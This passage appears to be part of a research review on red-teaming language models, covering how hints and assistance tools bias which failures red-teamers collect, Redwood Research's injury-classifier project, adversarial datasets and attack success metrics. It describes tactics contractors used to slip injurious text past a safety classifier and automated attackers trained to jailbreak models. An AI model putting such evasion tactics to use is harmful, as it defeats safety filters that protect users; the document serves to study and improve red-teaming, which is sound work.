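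Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of target model. Among their five targets, a typical difference between models (one standard deviation) changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.31, compared with 1.24 for the kind of harm and 1.16 for the template. But these five models have fairly similar defences. When the researchers added a commercial developer's frontier model, the factor for the target rose to about 5.7, so the conclusion doesn't hold when the comparison includes a well-defended model.

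Their advice to publish the instructions with the results doesn't depend on any of these numbers. If nobody asked red-teamers to look for a harm, readers can learn little about the model from its absence in the report, as with the missing code attacks in Anthropic's data.

### Prompts and categories from older datasets

Of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, ten had reused existing datasets and twelve had created their own. Reuse saves work and makes results easier to compare with published ones. It also brings in the original creators' idea of harm, which the interviewees rarely questioned. One interviewee who did question it removed 100 copyright prompts from a standard benchmark because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. Another said that the more than 100 supposedly different harmful actions in one dataset were mostly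 rewordings of the same ones.

Dataset creators also decide what to leave out. One team building a dataset about social stigmas kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. A practitioner on that team used a language model to write prompts for each risk category, to cover more topics, and combined them with prompts written by people, which he considered more subtle.

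Practitioners who collect conversations with real users have to choose when to set the categories. One fixed 22 categories in advance, and another sorted the conversations into six types afterwards. A list made in advance makes it easier to check that nothing the organiser cares about is missing, but it can leave out cases nobody expected. Ganguli and colleagues saw signs of this when reviewers tagging conversations by topic often chose "Other".

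Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students, and only three of the invited industry practitioners agreed to take part. The study therefore covers academic datasets better than red-teaming inside AI companies. None of the interviewees had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, although one pointed out that machines can't reliably judge some answers, such as instructions for making poison gas.

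### Limits on time, turns and methods

Organisers restrict red-teamers as well as help them. Feffer and colleagues found time limits ranging from 30 minutes in Anthropic's exercise to two weeks in a 2026 exercise by Shapira and colleagues. Gray Swan's participants, who were security professionals testing computer systems, received $2,000 for 10 hours. KAIST's participants, who had first-hand experience of the stereotypes they were testing for, received $38 for less than an hour. These budgets suit the search for different kinds of failure, so the number of failures found in each exercise is weak evidence of which model is safer.

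Some exercises limit the length of conversations. In a 2025 exercise on multilingual systems in the Asia-Pacific region, Kundu and colleagues scored submissions partly by the number of turns, and gave no points to those that exceeded a set number. Such a rule rewards efficient attacks and makes results easier to compare. It also discourages long conversations, even though one practitioner interviewed for the dataset study had found that a model may refuse a direct request but comply over several turns.

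Automated methods have query limits too. The one Feffer and colleagues used normally stops after 20. A similar cap might also work for people who bring their own software, because much of a program's advantage comes from the number of attempts it can make. But it wouldn't stop a participant from practising on another model first.

Few exercises seem to restrict methods. Feffer and colleagues classified 20 human exercises by whether they had such restrictions, and 16 had none. Their classification is loose, since the 16 include Meta's exercise, with its 30-word messages. Restrictions may concern damage rather than assistance. For instance, Gray Swan's professionals could report that a destructive action was possible but weren't allowed to carry it out.

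None of the thirteen dimensions covers which tools participants may use. An organiser could report on all thirteen, as Feffer and colleagues recommend, without saying whether the red-teamers had help from a language model. Organisers can ban outside tools, run separate tracks for assisted and unassisted work, or allow any tool and ask participants to name the one they used with each submission.

Model suppliers also have their own rules. One interviewed practitioner said OpenAI had cut off his laboratory's access after flagging its red-teaming as a violation of the terms of use. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their models and got no reply. A red-teamer may therefore lose access to a tool even if an organiser has allowed its use.

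### Help that participants don't mention

A ban or a separate unassisted track only works if people comply. The best evidence on this is a few years old and comes from another task. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked workers on Prolific, a platform for research studies, to summarise medical abstracts. The first of their two studies had 168 workers and no rule about language models, and the researchers estimated that about a third of the workers used one. This was at the low end of the range Veselovsky and colleagues had found on Mechanical Turk shortly before.

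In the second study, they randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups to test two ways of preventing this. One was to ask workers not to use language models, either directly or by stressing that the summary should be in their own words. The other was to make it harder, by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. These are the estimated shares of workers who used a model:

| Request | No obstacle | Text as image | No copy and paste |
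|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request alone made little difference, and even the strictest combinations left about 16%. The obstacles are probably weaker now. Veselovsky and colleagues noted at the time that tools were starting to read images and work without copying and pasting.

Asking workers afterwards whether they used a model isn't reliable. Of 31 workers who had almost certainly used one, because they finished impossibly fast or pasted in traces of the ChatGPT website, only 11 admitted it. A ban may make workers' answers less reliable. When workers could copy and paste, directly asking them not to use a model reduced admitted use from 15.8% to 3.0%, but estimated use only from 27.6% to 24.0%. However, each group had only about 80 workers, and when copying and pasting was disabled,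 admitted use rose after a direct request.

Enforcing tool rules by blocking copying can also remove evidence that a worker used a language model. In the first study, the classifier attributed 55% of the summaries to a language model when workers had copied text, and 9% when they hadn't.

The ban also lowered the quality of the summaries. Those that the classifier attributed to a language model kept 40.1% of the essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for the others, but they were much more similar to one another. When the request was direct, even the summaries classified as human-written kept fewer keywords.

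The figures may be lower for red-teaming, where some models refuse to help, or higher now that many more people use language models every day.

### The case for a ban and the case against

The best reason to ban tools is to measure what people can do without them. An experiment on a new tool needs an unassisted group, and if some of that group secretly use tools, the new tool looks less helpful than it is. In the earlier pricing example, a tool cuts the time per failure from 20 minutes to 13. Suppose 24% of the unassisted group, the share still using tools after a direct request not to, secretly use an equally good tool. The group then finds 0.76 × 3 + 0.24 × 4.6 = 3.4 failures an hour, or one every 17.7 minutes. The new tool therefore appears to save 27% of the time per failure instead of 35%.

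A ban also makes sense when the organiser recruits people for what they know from experience. KAIST chose participants who had lived with the stereotypes in question, so paying them to submit text generated by a language model would serve little purpose.

A ban on automated tools is hard to justify when testing whether a model can withstand deliberate attacks. Real attackers don't have to follow it, and the 190 automated methods in the review by Feffer and colleagues are mostly public. Their stronger attacking model also succeeded more often, so a model that resists people working by hand may still fail against people with good software. If some participants ignore the ban, they also gain an advantage over the honest ones.

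Allowing tools creates its own unfairness, because some participants can afford better models than others. An organiser can reduce this by giving everyone the same assistant and logging its use. The organiser can then also see which failures came from the assistant. Participants still need to disclose any outside tools they use, but the discounts for assisted work described earlier would discourage them from doing so.

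## How reliance on hints skews the sample

Participants usually find more failures when they can use hints, but the hints also affect which failures they find. The organiser may end up with a larger collection that contains fewer of the most needed failures.

### A model of what gets collected

Sort the possible failures into types, such as errors about dates and errors about negation. For each type i, let pᵢ be the share of attempts that people or hints direct at it, sᵢ the chance that such an attempt makes the target model fail, and vᵢ the chance that validators then accept it:

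confirmed failures of type i per attempt = pᵢ × sᵢ × vᵢ

A type's share of the collection is its product divided by the sum of the products for all types.

Take an invented case with three types. Unassisted participants direct 50% of their attempts at type A, 30% at B and 20% at C, and 10% of attempts at each type lead to a confirmed failure (this combines s and v). The organiser then adds a tool whose hints supply 70% of all attempts. Of the hinted attempts, 90% go to A, 8% to B and 2% to C. They succeed 40% of the time on A but still only 10% of the time on B and C. These are the results per 1,000 attempts:

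| | A | B | C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool: attempts | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Without the tool: confirmed failures | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| With the tool: unhinted attempts | 150 | 90 | 60 | 300 |
| Confirmed failures from these | 15 | 9 | 6 | 30 |
| With the tool: hinted attempts | 630 | 56 | 14 | 700 |
| Confirmed failures from these | 252 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 259 |
| With the tool: all confirmed failures | 267 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 289 |

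The overall success rate rises from 10% to 28.9%, but the number of confirmed C failures falls from 20 to 7.4. An organiser who looked only at the success rate would think the tool had nearly tripled the value of the work.

C's share of the collection falls from 20% to 2.6%, but a smaller share doesn't always mean failures have been lost. If the tool had raised the success rate on A to 40% without changing what people attempted, the organiser would have 200 A failures, 30 B failures and the same 20 C failures as before. C's share would be only 8%, with no failures lost. The number of C failures falls only because people make fewer attempts to find them.

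Speed could make up for this, but participants would need to make 2.7 times as many attempts per hour with the tool (20 / 7.4) to find as many C failures as before. That is a large speedup compared with *Models in the Loop*, where workers in the setting that found errors fastest wrote only about 1.4 times as many questions in the same time.

The unassisted mix of 50/30/20 reflects people's own habits, so it isn't necessarily right either. If nearly all the failures ordinary users encounter are type A, the tool may even make the collection more representative. Most organisers don't know the true mix, which makes the bias hard to measure.

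### Tests that depend on the model in the loop

Hints computed from the target model direct people towards that model's weaknesses. This is a problem for test data if other models have different weaknesses. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem mainly with an automatic filter, which allowed them to use 18 models as the target. Paying people to write a new dataset against each model would have been very expensive.

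The filter, AFLite, starts from an existing test set. It trains many weak classifiers on random parts of the training data, using the target model's internal representation of each text, and removes the test examples that most of these classifiers get right. It repeats this until there is little left to remove. The remaining examples are hard for that target model. One version of the assistant in *Models in the Loop* made a similar selection by ranking draft questions by whether the target model got them wrong.

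Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets and found that filtering with a stronger model generally made the tests harder for other models too. On one standard inference test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%. The ranking of the models also depended on which one was used for filtering. When a model was tested on data filtered with that same model, it typically fell several places and never rose.

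Some of the changes in ranking may be noise. After the harshest filtering, the models all scored between 35% and 45% on a task where guessing gives about 33%, so a few lucky answers could change the order. But noise alone would sometimes raise a model's rank when that model was used to filter the data, and this never happened.

Five workers had labelled each example in the two inference datasets, and filtering with stronger models also left examples that the workers agreed on less. It isn't clear whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

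There is less evidence for tests that people wrote. Phang and colleagues looked at two datasets described earlier, *Adversarial NLI* and AdversarialQA. Both were harder for all models, and the RoBERTa model scored well below chance on the inference rounds written against it. But only two of the 18 models had been targets in these collections, so the researchers drew no strong conclusion. The version that Phang and colleagues (2022) presented at a workshop added an automated attack that replaces words, and its conclusions were much the same.

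Sam Bowman, one of the team, takes a firmer position in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*. He considers a test made entirely of questions that one model got wrong. That model scores 0% by design, and similar models score badly. A person would also score 0% on a test made only of questions she had got wrong, and that wouldn't mean she can't read. Bowman and Dahl (2021) had already argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that such tests guarantee low scores but obscure the abilities a benchmark should measure.

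The argument about 0% doesn't apply to a test set that also keeps the questions the model got right, though hints can still skew those questions. Bowman also sees good uses for adversarial collection, including producing training data and studying how models behave. For a test, he recommends using adversarial collection to discover which phenomena matter, then hiring careful workers to write a representative sample of questions about them.

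Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several models at once. This should spread the disadvantage more evenly, but it would cost more and still favour examples that people disagree about. They also advise against judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it. By the same logic, an organiser who uses hints computed from one model shouldn't use the resulting test to compare that model with others.

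### Redwood's second look at its attacks

In 2022, some months after its paper on the injury classifier, Redwood Research published a more critical account of the project. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* discusses what was wrong with the failures that contractors had collected.

Redwood Research reports observing two problems: many contractors found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly, and most of their examples were borderline. In one borderline example, a character slits a man's throat in the prompt, and the completion hints, without quite saying, that someone else did the same thing the day before.

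Surge AI, one of the companies that supplied the contractors, describes two of the tactics in *How would a language model save Princess Peach?*. One was to say that a character will die unless something happens, and then write that it didn't happen. In Surge AI's example, a wizard can save a dying boy with a spell, and the completion says only that the wizard's wand stayed in his pocket. The other was to use unusual words for weapons and wounds, such as "falarica", an ancient weapon. Redwood's replacement menu could easily have led contractors to the second tactic, but people can invent both without a menu, and Surge AI doesn't say how the contractors found them.

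Redwood Research blames the borderline cases on its own instructions, which told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the completion injurious. The on-screen instructions, which Ziegler and colleagues reproduce in the original paper, also said that the label should "still clearly be a Yes". But contractors could watch the score change as they typed, while nothing measured how clear or severe the injury was, and making an injury vaguer is an easy way to lower the score.

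The tool encouraged the same behaviour, because its menu put the words that lowered the score most at the top. This makes the tool's contribution to the problem hard to separate from that of the instructions. Some contractors worked without the tool, but Redwood didn't publish a comparison of how severe their examples were. No group of contractors used the tool with instructions to find the worst failure they could.

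The closest thing to such a test came after publication, when a Redwood staff member spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a story in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass. A user who is looking for severe failures can therefore find them with the tool, although Redwood's researchers also used different methods from the contractors.

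Adversarial training may be a third cause. One researcher rated the severity of ten attacks on each of the four classifiers, without knowing which classifier each attack targeted. Attacks on the classifiers with more adversarial training were somewhat milder. This could mean that the training removed the worst weaknesses and left the borderline ones, but ten attacks per classifier is a small sample.

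Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial examples and only 0.39% of the ordinary ones, but this gap may not be further evidence, because most ordinary examples contained no injury and were easy to label. The ordinary data contained 2,447 injuries and 391 disagreements. If two-thirds of those disagreements concerned real injuries, labellers disagreed about injuries in the ordinary data about as often as they did about the adversarial examples.

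Redwood Research also suspected, but hadn't demonstrated, that the classifier might have learned to flag text for the odd word choices that editing with the tool could introduce. If so, it would have done better on attacks made with the tool without getting better at recognising injuries elsewhere.

A follow-up result fits this suspicion. At a 50% cut-off, the classifier still labelled more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in its validation data as safe, though most of them contained injuries. Its risk scores seem to have risen just enough for it to reject some attacks at the very strict thresholds in Redwood's tests. However, the models were small and may have been unable to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

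Contractors who worked without the tool needed 2.2 times as long to beat the final classifier as to beat the baseline, so the improvement wasn't limited to attacks with the tool's style. To test directly whether the final classifier had learned to recognise that style, people could edit harmless stories with the baseline classifier's menu. If the final classifier rejected the edited stories more often than the originals, it would probably have learned the style.

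Redwood Research proposed rewarding contractors for severity and retraining the classifier much more often. It had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool to collect training data. Both proposals are plausible, but Redwood calls its explanation "informed speculation" and moved on to simpler tasks instead of repeating the project with these changes.

### How readily people accept suggestions

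People may rely on a tool's suggestions so much that their own judgement adds little, even if the suggestions are good. The clearest recent evidence comes from a pre-registered labelling experiment with 410 crowdworkers, reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025). In the main part, workers read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 labels applied to each. Five people labelled each quote in each condition.

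Some workers had no help. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. The table compares the unassisted workers with the range for the three assisted groups:

| | Unassisted | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five workers also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose | 8% | 28–38% |
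| Average seconds per quote | 54 | 66–79 |

Workers who saw suggestions were more confident but no faster. They probably spent some of the extra time answering an additional question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Workers accepted most of the suggestions even though they had been told that these came from AI.

The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. Unassisted workers found four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw suggestions as plain text found 19. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels to grade GPT-4, its average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, not because its own labels had changed but because people had copied them.

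This result applies most directly to validation. A validator who sees an automated judge's verdict before deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful is doing almost the same task as these workers. If the judge tends to miss type C failures, validators may reject more of them, and those failures will be missing from the collection even if people find them. A simple remedy is to have validators give their own verdict before they see the judge's.

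Writers may be biased in the opposite direction. Bowman points out that common interfaces for adversarial collection can push writers away from the target model's answer when the correct answer is debatable. A writer who sees the model's answer and earns a bonus for disagreeing with it has a reason to choose another defensible answer. Asking her to mark her answer before the model replies would reduce this temptation.

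The evidence is less direct for attack writing, because writers produce new text instead of choosing from a fixed list. Experiments on other kinds of writing suggest that assistance can make people's work more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays alone or with one of two language models. Essays written with the model trained on human feedback were more alike and less varied in words and content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites a similar result by Doshi and Hauser, in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more alike. However, the paper describes the support from controlled studies as partial.

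Unlike essayists, attack writers usually learn within seconds whether a suggestion has worked. They will soon abandon a bad suggestion, but they have a strong incentive to reuse a good one, especially if each success earns a bonus. Feedback may therefore protect them from misleading hints while making them concentrate even more on the successful ones. None of these experiments tested this with red-teamers.

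### Retraining the target more often

Redwood's hope that frequent retraining would force people to change tactics has some support from the 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues. They compared the variety of sentences that people wrote with no model, with a fixed model and with a model retrained after every round:

| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
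| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Average similarity to the most similar other sentence | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |

Sentences written against the retrained model were the most varied on all three measures, but the differences were small. These sentences were also longer, which may explain some of the extra words.

The sentences also helped a newer model that they hadn't targeted. When Wallace and colleagues trained it on each set, its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with the sentences written without a model, 84.6% with those written against the fixed model and 85.8% with those written against the retrained one. But their writers had no hints apart from the model's predictions.

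Retraining the target may do less to broaden the sample when people rely on hints. Suppose that in the invented case it cuts the success rate of hinted attempts on A from 40% to 10%. Failures on A fall from 267 to 78 per 1,000 attempts, but failures on C stay at 7.4 because the hints still direct people to A. Retraining broadens the sample only if people or hints then move on to other attacks. A replacement menu computed from the current target adapts immediately, whereas a draft generator trained on old attacks may keep proposing them until someone retrains it too.

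Experiments with automated attackers also suggest that retraining the target isn't enough to keep attacks varied. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one language model to attack another, rewarded it only for success and retrained the target after every second update of the attacker. By the end, attacks on the same request had 61–63% of their original variety in each of three runs. A related experiment, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), found that updating the target delayed the loss of variety but made little difference to how much was eventually lost.

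One reason may be that the target in Tava's experiment didn't improve as fast as the attacker. The attacker's typical success rate against the current target rose from about 4% in the first updates to 40% in the last, so there was little pressure on it to change tactics that worked. In the experiment with human writers, success against the retrained model fell. People may also get bored with a tactic, which a program won't.

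### Quotas, more sources and different rewards

The invented case can be used to compare other remedies. For the third row below, half of the hints come from a second source, which directs 10% of attempts at A, 20% at B and 70% at C, and succeeds 10% of the time on each. In the last row, the organiser assigns participants a type first, in the original proportions, and gives them hints for 70% of the attempts at each type:

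| Design | Overall success | C failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 10.0% | 20 |
| Hints for 70% of attempts | 28.9% | 7.4 |
| The same, with half of the hints from a second source | 19.5% | 31.2 |
| Hints for 50% of attempts | 23.5% | 11 |
| Type assigned first, then hints for 70% of attempts | 20.5% | 20 |

A second source helps a lot here only because it was designed to point to C. In practice, two language models may suggest much the same things. In the labelling experiment, GPT-4's labels matched those of Llama, a model from another developer, better than they matched unassisted people's (an F1 score of 0.62 against 0.47). *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several specialised assistants may expose writers to a wider range of ideas than a single general one, but can also distract them.

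A quota of unassisted work gives more modest protection. It should be set as a share of attempts or working time, not of confirmed failures, because the two shares can differ widely. With hints for 70% of attempts, the other 30% produce only 10% of the confirmed failures. The quota also shows the organiser what people find without the tool. The organiser could then give the rare types more weight in training, but each C failure would need to count about nine and a half times as much to restore C's original share, and copying a handful of examples adds no variety.

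Assigning the type first keeps all 20 C failures and still doubles the overall success rate. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a similar division for automated attacks. One step produces varied ideas that seldom work, and another trains the attacker to make them effective. This increased variety with little loss of success. In human red-teaming, the organiser could choose the harm or the topic and let the tool help with the wording. But the organiser has to know the types in advance, and the most important failures may be of a type nobody has thought of.

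Rewards can leave that choice to participants. Surge AI warns that a flat bonus for each example encourages people to reuse simple strategies. In the invented case, a hinted attempt at A succeeds four times as often as an attempt at C, so the organiser would have to pay four times as much for a C failure to make C equally attractive. Paying for severity, as Redwood Research proposed, would give contractors less reason to submit borderline cases. But people often disagree about how harmful a reply is, so the organiser would need clear criteria or several raters.

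Novelty is even harder to reward, because a simple measure can mistake new wording for a new weakness. Many studies compare texts by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent them. As the title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) suggests, these comparisons can reflect length, which is a good reason to compare only texts of similar length. If the bonus depends on such a score, participants can earn it by padding or rephrasing an old attack. A person who knows the earlier failures would probably judge novelty better but cost more.

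### Recording hints and failed attempts

Recording hints lets the organiser see the skew, though it doesn't correct the sample. For every attempt, the software should save which hints the participant saw, which she used, and the text before and after she used them. In the invented case, 97% of the confirmed failures from hinted attempts are of type A, compared with 50% of those from unhinted attempts. Without the record, the organiser would see only that 92% of all confirmed failures are of type A, and might conclude that the model rarely fails on types B and C.

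Failed attempts matter as much as successful ones because the success rate depends on both. With the tool, participants directed 74 of the 1,000 attempts at C, and 7.4 succeeded, which is still 10%. The model is as weak on C as before, but people are testing C less. A safety report that gave only the number of successful attempts would suggest that the weakness had shrunk.

Someone still has to sort the attempts into types, and participants may not report hints from outside tools. Even an incomplete record would help answer questions Redwood's project left open, such as whether borderline examples came mainly from the menu.

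### Failures that people would miss alone

The invented case assumes that people already try every type of failure. If unassisted participants never attempted type C, the 14 attempts prompted by hints would produce 1.4 C failures per 1,000 attempts, up from zero. A tool can therefore make a collection more lopsided and still extend it to a new type of failure.

The persona interface described earlier is an example. Deng and colleagues report that all their participants were surprised by prompts generated from personas they had written, and said they would not have thought of those directions. Even unrealistic prompts gave them ideas. However, the study was small and relied on participants' own accounts, and nobody checked whether other red-teamers would have found the same failures without the tool.

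Hints may also be particularly useful for finding severe failures. Writing the story about the exploding eyes took several passes of replacing words with the menu's best suggestions. Redwood Research guesses that the tool would save much more time on severe failures than on the borderline ones in its timed experiment.

Automation seems to have a similar advantage in thorough searches. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses 214,271 attempts at 30 security challenges. Automation helped most when a challenge required systematic exploration, while manual attacks sometimes did better on creative problems and were often faster when they succeeded. Participants chose their own methods, and only 5.2% used automation, so differences in skill may explain part of these results.

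According to *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), people were 5 to 10 times more effective at finding bugs in language models when they used AdaTest, a tool that suggests test cases and learns from their feedback. But *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) reports a trial of another tool, CoDev, on a model that AdaTest's developers had already tested and repaired until failures became hard to find. CoDev quickly revealed about five more kinds of failure for each concept those developers had worked on. The comparison comes from CoDev's own developers, but it is a good reason to try a different kind of help before concluding that a model has few failures left.

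## How the designs are tested

If an organiser adds a hint and the error rate goes up, the hint may have helped, or it may have changed what counts as a success. Studies of hints use six kinds of measure:

| Measure | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Validated model error rate | How often an attempt leads to a confirmed failure | Mild, repeated and mislabelled failures all count in full |
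| Time per validated error | What a confirmed failure costs in writing time | Easy failures look like efficiency, and validation costs extra |
| Variety | Whether the failures differ | Old weaknesses in new words |
| Severity | Whether the failures matter | Raters disagree, and mild failures pull down the average |
| Performance after training | Whether the data improve a model | The answer depends on the test set |
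| Success of fresh attackers | Whether the improved model is harder to break | The answer depends on the attackers' skill, time and help |

### What a higher error rate can hide

Suppose a hint raises the number of confirmed failures from 20 to 60 per 1,000 attempts. If the extra 40 all came from one writer reusing a single weakness, the organiser has paid for 40 examples of the same problem. Counting distinct weaknesses per paid hour would show this, but someone has to decide which failures reflect the same weakness.

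The extra failures may also be mild. Suppose the 20 unassisted failures include 10 severe ones, and the 60 assisted failures include 15. The severe share falls from 50% to 25%, even though the hint produced five more severe failures. A study should therefore report the number of failures per hour at each level of severity, since neither the total nor the average severity is enough.

Mislabelled examples are the hardest problem to see, because confirmed errors are rare and even a few bad examples can make up a large part of the total. Take an invented case in which real failures are 1.4% of questions both with and without a hint. In the unassisted group, 5% of questions have a wrong answer marked. In the hinted group it is 20%, because the software picks drafts where the model's answer doesn't match the marked one. The model "fails" on all these questions, and validators wrongly accept one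 in ten:

- unassisted: 1.4% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.9%
- hinted: 1.4% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.4%

The measured rate almost doubles, even though the hint has not led to any more real failures. Validators do make such mistakes. In *Models in the Loop*, three validators checked every question, and Bartolo and colleagues put their agreement at 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An organiser can estimate how much these mistakes affect the results by adding questions with known wrong answers to the validators' work, or by having an expert recheck a random sample of confirmed failures from each group.

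### Comparing attack success rates

For chat models, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge considers successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often compare these rates when the comparison means little. It treats a rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attackers make, and the conditions under which they work. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the judge measures them well. A judge's verdict, like a validator's, is only a proxy for the real criterion.

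A test of a hint should use the same success criterion and the same requests for people who get the hint and people who don't. Keeping the requests the same is difficult when people choose their own targets, because a hint may lead them to ask for different things. An organiser can give both groups the same list of harms to work through, but the test then can't measure whether the hint improves people's choice of harms.

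Writers with and without assistance must also get the same number of tries. If a single attack works 10% of the time and the tries are independent, at least one of ten will work 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A tool that tests ten drafts against the model and shows the writer the best one would therefore look more than six times as effective as a single unaided try, even if each draft were no better than a person's.

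At the end of training in Tava's automated experiment, the three attackers succeeded with their first attack on 73%, 58% and 81% of the test requests. When Tava counted a success on any of eight attacks, all three scored 100%, so the differences between them did not show up on this looser measure.

### Measuring variety

Tava measures variety among attacks written for the same harmful request. It averages the distance between the embeddings of every pair, then divides by the same average for attacks the attacker wrote before training. Comparing within a request is sensible because a longer list of requests would otherwise look like a wider range of tactics.

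Attack length still affects the measure of variety. Even before training, pairs of short attacks were further apart than pairs of long ones, and in two of the three runs the attacks doubled in length. Tava therefore also compared attacks of similar length. This raised the estimate of remaining variety from 61–63% to 68–72% of the original, so the result no longer clearly met the experiment's own standard for a loss, a fall of at least a quarter. Variety still narrowed somewhat in all three runs. Requests framed as fiction or as hypothetical cases grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end, though a program assigned these labels and no person checked them.

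Tava also stopped training after seeing results that favoured the conclusion, partly for reasons of budget, so the stated uncertainty is probably too small.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) compares trained attackers with one another, whereas Tava compares each attacker with its earlier self. The 2026 paper found that the more successful trained attackers also produced more varied attacks, which seems to be the opposite of Tava's result. But in a comparison closer to Tava's, it found that an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained models. A study of hints could also confuse these two kinds of comparison. The writers who succeed most with a tool may also produce the most varied attacks of anyone using it, even while the tool makes everyone's attacks less varied than they would be without it.

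### A randomised study of adversarial writing

The largest experiment with people tested whether having writers attack a model helps at all. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to try to fool a BERT model, try to fool an ELECTRA model, or write ordinary questions without seeing a model.

Writers in every group worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and earned $0.75 for writing five questions per passage. Writers in the two adversarial groups also earned $0.15 for every question the model got wrong, which could double their pay. Of the 984 people who took part, 741 were writers. The writers produced about 50,000 questions per group over seven months, at a cost of about $50,000.

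To compare the questions fairly, Kaushik and colleagues took every passage on which at least one question had fooled the model and built three training sets. If two of a passage's five questions had fooled the model, they put those two in the first set, two random questions from the same adversarial group in the second, and two random ordinary questions in the third. The three sets therefore covered the same passages and were the same size, with about 11,300 questions each for BERT and about 14,600 for ELECTRA. The researchers then trained three kinds of model on each set, ten times each.

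These are the F1 scores of RoBERTa models trained on the sets collected with BERT. The last two rows are simple averages of the published scores:

| Test | Only questions that fooled BERT | Any questions from the adversarial group | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that fooled BERT | 71.2 | 69.8 | 65.3 |
| New ordinary questions | 84.8 | 87.8 | 88.9 |
| Natural Questions, the source of the passages | 55.1 | 64.9 | 62.8 |
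| AdversarialQA (three sets) | 45.5 | 46.2 | 36.8 |
| MRQA (twelve datasets) | 51.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |

Training the model on adversarial questions helped it answer other adversarial questions, including those in AdversarialQA, but training on ordinary questions worked better for the broader MRQA collection. Ordinary questions had a larger advantage with BERT, giving significantly better results than adversarial ones on nine of the twelve datasets, by more than 10 points of exact-match accuracy on six of them. DROP, which was also collected adversarially, was one of the exceptions to the general pattern.

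Training on adversarial questions didn't always improve results on adversarial tests. ELECTRA models trained on questions written against ELECTRA did no better on AdversarialQA than those trained on ordinary questions. When Kaushik and colleagues added the 23,100 questions used to train the target models, the differences generally shrank. For RoBERTa, the gap on MRQA between models trained on ordinary questions and those trained on the random adversarial ones fell from 1.9 points to 1.1.

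### Successes trained worse than attempts

The middle column of the table is the most relevant to hints. RoBERTa did better when trained on the random sample of attempts than on the successes alone, except on new questions that fooled BERT and, by a very small margin, on one of the AdversarialQA sets. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. A hint that only increased the share of successes in a training set could therefore make the set worse.

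Bad labels may explain part of this. Kaushik and colleagues paid the bonus as soon as the model gave a wrong answer, and sent only about 20% of the questions to validators. They discarded all of a writer's work if validators rejected at least a fifth of the questions they checked, but a careful writer's occasional mistakes stayed in. If 5% of all questions are mislabelled and the model is marked wrong on every one of them, and it is marked wrong on 25% of questions overall, then 20% of the questions that fooled it are mislabelled, compared with 5% of the random sample.

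The successes also covered a narrower range. Each of the BERT development sets has 1,130 questions, and Kaushik and colleagues found that 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial ones and 50 of those that fooled the model. Because they had assigned writers at random, these counts separate two sources of sample bias. The drop from 148 to 103 comes from what people chose to write when they were attacking a model, and the drop from 103 to 50 comes from keeping only the successes. Keeping the failed attempts as well would undo only the second drop.

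The experiment gave the three groups the same number of questions to train on. Adversarial questions took longer and cost more, so a comparison at equal cost would probably have favoured ordinary writing further.

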